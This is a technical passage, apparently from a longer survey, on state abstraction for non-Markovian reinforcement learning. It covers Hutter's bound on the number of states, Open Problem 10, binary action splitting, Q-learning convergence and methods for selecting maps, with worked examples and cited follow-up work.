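Hutter then uses the action-values to define the map. With rewards between 0 and 1, every action-value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hutter divides this range into intervals of width ε and defines a history's state as the list of intervals that contain its action-values, one for each action. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, a history with action-values 6.3 and 7.8 shares a state with one whose values are 6.4 and 7.6, because both first values lie between 6 and 6.5 and both second values lie between 7.5 and 8.

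Histories in the same state now have action-values within ε of each other, so the theorem applies. To keep the policy's loss below some chosen amount ε′, the intervals need a width of ε = ε′(1 − γ)²/2. Dividing the range 1/(1 − γ) by this width gives 2/(ε′(1 − γ)³) intervals for each action. With |A| actions, the number of states is therefore at most

|S| ≤ (2/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

Hutter's original bound has a 3 instead of the 2 because it allows for an extra grid point at zero. Majeed and Hutter (2020) removed that point.

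For γ = 0.9, a loss of at most 0.1 and four actions, the intervals are 0.0005 wide. Each action has 20,000 intervals, which gives 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10^17, possible states. With the original constant, the bound is 8.1 × 10^17.

The formula contains only the discount factor, the accepted loss and the number of actions. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how many observations there are, how far back the relevant events lie, or whether the laws of the world change over time. The Pac-Man game that MC-AIXI-CTW played has about 10^60 states, and a game a trillion times larger would have the same bound. In the 2020 paper, Majeed and Hutter say they know of no other method with a bound that holds for all problems.

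Markov maps cannot have such a bound, because each of their states must be enough to predict the next. In one of Majeed and Hutter's examples, a Markov map that works for low-resolution images needs more states when the resolution increases, because there is more detail to predict. If the extra detail does not affect which actions lead to reward, the action-values stay the same, and so do the states of Hutter's map.

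The bound is less useful for estimating how much memory an agent needs. Storing one byte for each of 1.6 × 10^17 states would take 160 million gigabytes, and an agent would need to visit a state several times to learn anything about it. With ten actions, the bound rises to about 10^43. Majeed and Hutter later made the bound grow far more slowly with the number of actions by splitting each action into a series of yes-or-no choices. But the bound is only an upper limit, and most of the possible states may never occur. In the corridor, the grid has the same 20,000 intervals per action, but only five combinations appear.

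### Why the bound is not an algorithm

Hutter's map assigns a history to a state based on the optimal action-values after that history. An agent that had these values could take the action with the highest value, without any states or surrogate. Hutter raises this objection himself and says the detour would be pointless.

Even a known map φ could be hard to use, because the bound covers only the number of states, not the work of computing φ. Suppose a screen shows a new random number at each step, hundreds of digits long and not divisible by 2 or 5. Its smallest prime factor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the agent earns a reward by pressing the button with that digit. Four states are enough for this world, one for each correct button, but computing φ requires factoring the number. Similarly, the states on the way to the doors in the five-state corridor need no memory only because φ can search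 the whole history.

The theorem gives a search for maps a weaker target than the Markov property. If at least one of an agent's candidate maps groups together histories with similar action-values, the agent can use that map's surrogate even if its states aren't Markov. Criteria that require Markov states, including Hutter's own code length from 2009, may reject a map that would have worked well. The agent still needs another way to recognise a good map, since it can't check the condition on Q* directly.

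Hutter also suggests that the theorem may explain the old observation that learning algorithms designed for MDPs sometimes work well on other problems. This is plausible when the agent's states happen to capture the action-values. It would also explain why the algorithms sometimes fail, since nothing guarantees good results when the states omit something that affects those values.

### Grouping by value and best action

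An agent can represent a good policy with just one state per action, by mapping each history to the state for its best action. Hutter's map has additional states so that the agent can find the policy by solving the surrogate. This raises the question of how many of these extra states are needed.

The grid on Q* records the value of every action, including those the agent would never take. Hutter considers a coarser map that records only the optimal value V*(h), rounded to the grid, and the best action. With four actions and intervals of 0.0005, this map has about 80,000 states instead of 1.6 × 10^17, and the count grows only linearly with the number of actions. In principle, one could drop the best action from the state by renaming the actions after each history so that the best one is always "action 1", but this again requires knowing the optimal policy.

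Hutter proves a weaker guarantee for this map. If all histories in a state have the same best action and their optimal values differ by at most ε, then v*(φ(h)) differs from V*(h) by at most 3ε/(1 − γ)². For intervals of 0.0005 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.15. The surrogate's action-values are within the same bound of the weighted averages of Q*(h, a), but not necessarily of Q*(h, a) for a particular history.

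When ε is 0, the shared best action is also optimal in the surrogate. The policy that always takes this action has value V* in every surrogate state. Taking some other action a first is worth the weighted average of Q*(h, a). Since Q*(h, a) never exceeds V*(h), this average cannot exceed V*, so no change of action improves the policy.

This argument depends on V* being the same throughout each state. Hutter shows what can go wrong without that condition, in a world with two observations and two actions, α and β:

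| Observation | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reward 1/6, then observation 0 | Reward 0, then observation 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| 1 | Reward 1, then observation 0 | Reward 1/2, then observation 0 or 1 with equal probability |

Let γ be 0, so that only the next reward counts. Action α is then better after either observation, so a single state seems to be enough.

We now build the surrogate from what the agent experiences when it keeps taking the same action. If it always takes α, it sees only observation 0 and receives a reward of 1/6 per step. If it always takes β, it sees both observations equally often and receives an average reward of 1/4. The surrogate has a single state, where α is worth 1/6 and β is worth 1/4, so its optimal action is β, which is the wrong action after either observation.

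The mistake comes from the weights. Action β leads to observation 1 more often, and rewards are higher there. This shouldn't matter when γ = 0, but it raises β's value in the surrogate because the data for β include more steps that began at observation 1. If both actions had the same weights, α would have the higher value. The example works for every γ below 2/5, and Hutter states that other examples cover all larger values below 1. The two observations have optimal values of 1/6 and 1, so a map that also recorded V* would have assigned them to different states.

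### Open Problem 10 and its answer

When the values in a state are close but not equal, Hutter's theorem for V* limits the errors in the surrogate's values but not the loss from following the surrogate's policy. Hutter left open, as Open Problem 10, whether that loss has a bound of the form ε/(1 − γ)^k for some fixed power k. He wrote that such a bound would have been the paper's main result if he could have proved it.

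He noted that one might expect the loss to be small when ε is small, because it is zero when ε is zero. But he also noted that the proof shows only that the surrogate's chosen action is nearly optimal on average over the histories in a state, so that action could still be terrible after a few histories with very little weight.

The answer is no. Hutter gave a counterexample in the journal version, *Extreme state aggregation beyond Markov decision processes* (2016). As Majeed and Hutter summarise it in their 2018 paper, the surrogate's policy can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

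A simpler case shows how low-weight histories can cause this. Suppose γ is 0 and observations x and y are equally common whatever the agent does. The table gives the rewards.

| Observation | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| y | 0.50 | 0 |

Action α is best after both observations, and the optimal values differ by only 0.02, so the coarser map may put x and y in one state. Suppose that, while gathering data, the agent took β 99 per cent of the time after x and α 99 per cent of the time after y. Nearly all the data on β then come from x, so β's value in the surrogate is 0.99 × 0.51, or about 0.505. Nearly all the data on α come from y, so α's value is about 0.500. An agent that follows the surrogate's optimal policy therefore takes β and earns nothing after y, where it could have earned 0.50.

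The problem remains even when the optimal values are closer. If the rewards after x are 0.502 and 0.501, and the agent follows the same habits 99.9 per cent of the time, β is again the better action in the surrogate and the loss after y is still 0.50. A map based on Q* would not group x and y, because the value of β differs by about half a point between them.

Majeed and Hutter's 2018 theorem for V* requires a condition on B instead of a shared best action. It too bounds only the errors in the values, unless the grouping is exact.

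Majeed proposes a different repair in the thesis. Histories may share a state only if they have close optimal values, the same best action and the same set of nearly optimal actions. In the example, if "nearly optimal" means within 0.03 of the best, both actions are nearly optimal after x but only α is nearly optimal after y, so the two observations belong in different states. When γ is 0, this prevents the mistake as long as the margin is wider than the differences in V*. An action outside the set is worse than the best by more than the margin after every history in the state, so no choice of weights can make it look better than the best action.

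Majeed conjectures that the repair works for every γ, using a number of states that grows as 2^|A| because each subset of the actions may need its own states. This factor is only 16 for four actions but about a million for 20. The counterexample from 2016 doesn't apply, because the new condition separates the histories that the counterexample depends on. Majeed found no counterexample among randomly generated MDPs, but left a proof to later work.

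## Making abstractions learnable: actions, convergence and search

An agent cannot yet use the small maps that Hutter's bound guarantees. The bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, a learning algorithm may not converge to the right values when the states are not Markov, and the agent still has to find such a map.

### Splitting each action into binary choices

In 2020, Majeed and Hutter reduced the exponent in the bound from the number of actions to 2 by letting the agent choose each action through a series of binary decisions.

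Each action gets a code of d bits. Four actions need two bits, while five need three, with the three spare codes assigned to copies of existing actions. The agent picks one bit at a time, and a buffer between the agent and the environment collects the bits. Until the code is complete, the buffer repeats the last observation and gives a reward of 0. It then sends the action to the environment and passes the real percept back to the agent.

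These extra steps would discount real rewards too heavily, so the binary problem uses the discount factor λ = γ^(1/d), which makes the discount after d binary steps exactly γ. For four actions and γ = 0.9, λ is about 0.949.

Once the agent has chosen i bits, its latest choice is worth

λ^(d−i) · maxₐ Q*(h, a),  over all actions a whose code begins with those i bits

Suppose the actions 00, 01, 10 and 11 have action-values of 5, 8, 6 and 7. Starting with 0 is worth 0.949 × 8, or 7.59, and starting with 1 is worth 0.949 × 7, or 6.64. The agent therefore picks 0 and then 1, giving 01, the best of the four actions.

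Policies that are near-optimal in the binary problem are also near-optimal in the original. At the start of a code, every policy's value in the binary problem is λ^(d−1) times its value in the original one, so losses shrink by the same factor. In the example, a policy that loses at most 0.095 in the binary problem loses at most 0.1 in the original.

Applying Hutter's bound to the binary problem, which has only two actions, gives

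|S| ≤ 4⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ² ε² (1 − γ)⁶)

where ε is the loss the designer accepts and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The unfinished codes create many additional histories, but Hutter's bound doesn't depend on the number of histories. The table uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Its last column gives the number of binary steps after which the remaining rewards can add up to at most one per cent of the greatest possible total.

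| Actions | Original bound | Bound with binary choices | Binary steps to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^11 | 88 |
| 16 | 7 × 10^68 | 8 × 10^12 | 175 |
| 1,024 | about 10^4404 | 9 × 10^14 | 438 |

At one byte per state, the bound for four actions falls from 160 million gigabytes to 360.

Splitting each action into binary choices means the agent must plan over more steps. Without the split, it would have to look only 44 steps ahead. The split does not help an exhaustive search, since ten binary choices lead to the same 1,024 branches as one choice among 1,024 actions. Majeed and Hutter expect little benefit for Monte Carlo planning and more for methods such as Q-learning. If the environment is already an MDP, adding the bits chosen so far to the state keeps it an MDP but multiplies the number of states by |A| − 1. An MDP with 100 states and eight actions becomes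 one with 700 states and two actions per state, so the agent has 1,400 values to learn instead of 800.

The new bound still grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For four actions and the same ε, raising γ to 0.99 increases it to about 3 × 10^17. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) improves the bound with a different kind of map. For the unscaled values used here, the improved bound grows as (log|A|)³/(ε(1 − γ)³), roughly the square root of the earlier one. Majeed and Hutter had previously described this cubic dependence on 1/(1 − γ) as the best achievable even for Markov maps. The improvement still relies on binary choices when there are many actions. Without them, the improved bound contains the factor |A| · 2^|A|, which is about 10^311 for 1,024 actions.

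### Merging actions as well as histories

Some actions do the same job in different situations, and an agent can save effort by merging them. A homomorphism maps each history-action pair to a state and an abstract action. In the grid that Majeed and Hutter used in 2018, the target is in the top right corner, and the two sides of the diagonal through it are nearly mirror images. Reflection across this diagonal turns "up" into "right" and "down" into "left".

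Moving up from one cell is therefore worth about as much as moving right from its mirror image. A map that groups only histories cannot merge the two cells, because "up" has a different value in each. A homomorphism can merge them by giving them a shared abstract action that means "up" in one cell and "right" in the other. Merging all such pairs roughly halves the number of cells.

The agent solves the surrogate MDP for the merged pairs. When the solution selects an abstract action, the agent takes any real action that maps to it after the current history. As with Hutter's maps, merged pairs need only have close optimal action-values. Majeed also assumes that the state depends on the history alone, because otherwise the agent's current state could depend on an action it has not yet chosen.

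Options, which are routines that last several steps, such as walking to a door, abstract actions over time instead. Majeed knew of no comparable guarantees for options in general. For ordinary MDPs, however, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes combinations of state maps and options that preserve value. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) keeps a small set of representative actions and groups states by their optimal action-values. Its error terms grow as the grouping becomes coarser.

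### When Q-learning converges

With a suitable map, an agent can learn action-values directly, without first estimating a surrogate MDP. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r′ and reaches state s′. Q-learning then updates its estimate:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [r′ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The target is r′ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′), and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. In an MDP, the average target depends only on the current estimates, the state and the action. If the states are not Markov, this average also depends on the history, so the standard proof of convergence does not apply.

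Majeed proves that the estimates still converge to Q* with probability one under four conditions:

- For each action, all histories in a state have exactly the same optimal action-value.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

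The third condition is that the agent can keep returning to every state. Majeed ensures this by assuming that all states stay reachable under any policy. As long as the agent keeps exploring, its behaviour doesn't affect the limit.

Hutter's world with four observations and two states shows why convergence is possible. The correct values are 4.74 for state 0 and 5.26 for state 1. Suppose the estimates start at 8 and 3. Observations 00 and 10 both belong to state 0. After 00, the average target is 0.24 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3), or 5.19. After 10, it is 0.9 × 3, or 2.70. These targets are off by 0.45 and 2.04, so both are closer to the correct value than the starting estimate, which was 3.26 too high.

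After every history, the average target's error is at most γ times the largest error in the current estimates. The correct values are also the same for every history in a state, so all the targets move the estimates towards the same values, regardless of the order in which the histories occur.

Majeed simulated this world with the same starting estimates. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates converged to the correct values. In a second simulation, the agent enters one of two keys into a lock. The lock accepts the right key with a probability equal to the share of keys it has accepted so far, but at least 1 per cent. The state records only whether the lock has just rejected zero, one, or at least two keys in a row. The rewards exactly offset the changing chance of acceptance, so the right key is always worth 3, 1 or 0, depending on the state. Averaged over 50 runs, the Q-learning estimates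 again converged, although the chance of acceptance depends on the entire history. Both worlds satisfy the first condition by design, so the simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show how often real problems satisfy that condition.

### Convergence to the wrong values

Majeed's theorem does not cover the maps behind Hutter's bound, because those maps group action-values that are close but not equal. Majeed left this case open, noting that Q-learning with approximate values sometimes diverges.

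Other researchers have proved convergence by making assumptions about the environment's long-run behaviour instead of requiring equal action-values. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives such a theorem for ergodic environments, in which long-run averages converge. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) describes what the algorithms learn using an MDP built from the long-run behaviour of the states. This is a surrogate MDP whose weights come from the agent's behaviour. Hutter's bound on values holds for any weights, so if the action-values in each state differ by at most ε, the learned values should be within ε/(1 − γ) of Q*. This would extend Majeed's result to approximate maps, but only in environments with stable long-run averages.

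Convergence alone is weak evidence that the map is good. In the corridor with the lamp, suppose the map keeps only the agent's position and the agent opens doors at random while it learns. The estimates settle at 0.5 for each door, and the resulting policy picks the wrong door half the time. Majeed calls states with equal action-values the largest class on which Q-learning can converge, but this holds only for convergence to Q*.

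### Comparing candidate maps

Abel asks that an abstraction preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. Hutter's map preserves near-optimal behaviour but is not efficient to learn. Majeed outlines methods for choosing from a list of candidate maps. These methods assume unlimited data and an environment with bounded memory, and none comes with a proof that the whole procedure works.

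One method, which extends an idea of Hutter's, compares the action-values that Q-learning finds under two maps, one of which splits the states of the other. It selects the coarser map if the values are the same and the finer map if they differ, since a difference means the coarser map has mixed histories with different values.

In the corridor, a map without the lamp's colour gives each door a value of 0.5, while a map with the colour gives 1 and 0. The method therefore keeps the colour, which Hutter's 2009 code-length criterion would drop because it takes many bits to encode. The method leaves out whether the number of earlier walks is odd or even, because adding it changes no values.

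Often neither map splits the other's states. For example, one may record the colour and the other whether the number of walks is odd or even. The method then builds a product map, whose states are pairs of states from the two maps. It chooses the colour map, because that map gives the same values as the product and the other doesn't. Learning the product's values can take a long time, because two maps with 1,000 states each can have a product with a million states, and Q-learning has to visit each of them many times.

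Real estimates are never exactly equal, so Majeed also allows a tolerance. This makes similarity inconsistent. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, 0.50 is similar to 0.58 and 0.58 is similar to 0.66, but 0.50 is not similar to 0.66. Majeed therefore sorts the maps into groups one by one, adding a map to a group only if it is similar to every member. If similarity within these groups is consistent, and the coarsest suitable map is on the list, that map ranks first. In the final version, the map whose values are closer to those of the product ranks higher instead. This version is meant to find the best available approximation even if no ideal map is on the list, but Majeed only conjectures that it ranks all maps consistently.

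Pairwise comparison can also miss details that matter only together. Suppose the corridor has two lamps, and the left door gives the reward if their colours match. Recording either lamp alone leaves both doors at 0.5, so a map with one lamp loses to a map with none. The method finds the right map if a candidate with both lamps is on the list, but otherwise it can settle on the map with no lamps.

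### Choosing by errors and description length

Majeed's other proposal gives each map ψ the score

MSE(ψ) + α K(ψ)

and picks the map with the lowest score. MSE is the mean squared difference between the action-values that Q-learning estimates with the map and the discounted rewards that the agent actually received afterwards. K(ψ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the map, and the constant α (not a learning rate here) sets how much simplicity counts. Since K is incomputable, a practical version needs another measure of complexity, which Majeed allows.

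Unlike the 2009 criterion, this score does not require the agent to encode the sequence of states. But it compares optimal values with rewards from behaviour that may be far from optimal. Suppose γ is 0.9, each walk through the corridor is a separate task, and the agent opens doors at random. A map that includes the lamp's colour predicts 0.729 at the lamp, because that is the optimal value, but the actual return is 0.729 or 0 with equal probability. Over the four decisions of a walk, its squared errors total about 1.00 on average. The map without the colour predicts half as much at each step, and its squared errors total 0.75.

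The map without the colour therefore wins even before complexity is counted. Majeed suggests that the agent mostly follow the best policy for its current map, but that doesn't help here because, without the colour, every policy picks the right door half the time and the errors stay the same. A better score would compare the rewards with the value of the policy that produced them. The map with the colour would then have a total squared error of about 0.50 and would win unless α were too large.

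### Testing maps based on optimal values

Hutter's counterexample shows that maps based on optimal value and best action can lead to very large losses after some histories. Majeed and McMahon tested whether these losses occur mainly in rare situations, so that the average loss might still be small.

The experiment used 1,000 random MDPs for each setting, each with 64 states and two actions. In each MDP, it grouped states with the same best action and similar optimal values, then solved the surrogate MDP. It kept only MDPs in which the surrogate's policy was not optimal. For each state, it compared the policy's loss with the state's rarity, measured as −log₂ of the share of time the agent spends there. The noise setting controls how far values within a group can differ, and a noise of 1 allows a difference of up to 2.

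| What varied | Setting | Correlation between loss and rarity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, with four states per group | 1 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| | 5 | 0.002 | 0.58 |
| | 10 | 0.004 | 0.29 |
| | 15 | −0.002 | 0.61 |
| | 20 | −0.005 | 0.17 |
| Average number of states per group | 2 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| | 4 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| | 16 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| | 32 | 0.005 | 0.21 |

Losses and rarity have essentially no linear relationship. Even the correlation with a p-value of 0.03 explains less than 0.01 per cent of the variation in losses. Majeed concludes that the average loss probably has no useful bound. The correlations alone don't establish this, since losses could be unrelated to rarity and still be small everywhere.

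A second test measured the average loss directly, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. With a noise of 1 and four states per group, the loss exceeded 10 in most of the 1,000 MDPs. Majeed reports that the expected bound did not appear even when the noise was 0, which is hard to reconcile with Hutter's theorem for groups with exactly equal values. Either numerical errors affected the results or the groups did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the test is weak evidence about the average loss.

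Majeed used the same experiments to search for counterexamples to the conjecture about nearly optimal actions. Every surrogate led to an optimal policy, but random MDPs with two actions may not include the difficult cases.

### Learning the map and the policy together

In *Adaptive Agent Design*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) judge a map by the reward it leads to instead of an indirect score. Their agent computes its next state from its current state, its action and the new observation, using a rule with adjustable parameters. For each setting of the parameters, it learns a policy from stored data and tries it in the real environment, then uses the results to choose the next setting. In the corridor, a rule that remembers the lamp's colour can earn twice as much as one that forgets it, so judging rules by reward directly favours keeping the colour.

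The learning step uses soft Q-learning, which gives better actions higher probabilities instead of always choosing the best one. Velicheti and colleagues prove that it converges for each fixed rule, even in non-Markov environments, if the long-run statistics are stable and the data cover every state and action. Choosing actions randomly in this way lowers value by at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ), where τ controls the amount of randomness. For four actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, this is about 0.14. They give no bound for general environments on the additional loss from information the state omits.

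They prove more for partially observable MDPs, where the agent receives only partial information about a hidden Markov state. One version of the search approaches a setting where small adjustments give no first-order improvement. Another searches over mixtures of a fixed set of rules and eventually finds the best mixture, though even that may be poor if none of the rules keeps the information the agent needs.

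*Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) lets the agent learn which observations to keep in a fixed-size memory. In a long corridor, it could keep the lamp's colour and discard everything it saw on the way. The paper proves that Q-learning finds an optimal policy if the memory is large enough and its states preserve the distinctions that matter for value. This guarantee covers learning what to remember, but its condition on values resembles Majeed's and is just as hard for an agent to check in advance.

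Other recent guarantees start from a suitable map or a simpler environment. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with an ideal rule for updating the agent's state, the best policy based on that state is as good as the best policy based on the full history. In one example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart observes only velocities and adds them up to recover positions. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) chooses the map and the policy together, but in ordinary MDPs. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a given map with an unknown error. It proves that this error only adds to the loss of an optimistic learner, which favours actions that might still turn out well, and that the learner doesn't need to know the error's size.

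None of these results shows how an agent in an arbitrary environment can learn a map that both stays within Hutter's limit on the number of states and guarantees near-optimal behaviour. Velicheti and colleagues explain that the loss from missing information can be bounded only if the environment has some structure. In partially observable MDPs, for example, the loss is bounded if errors in the agent's estimate of the hidden state fade over time. Those errors may not fade in an environment where one early observation matters forever.
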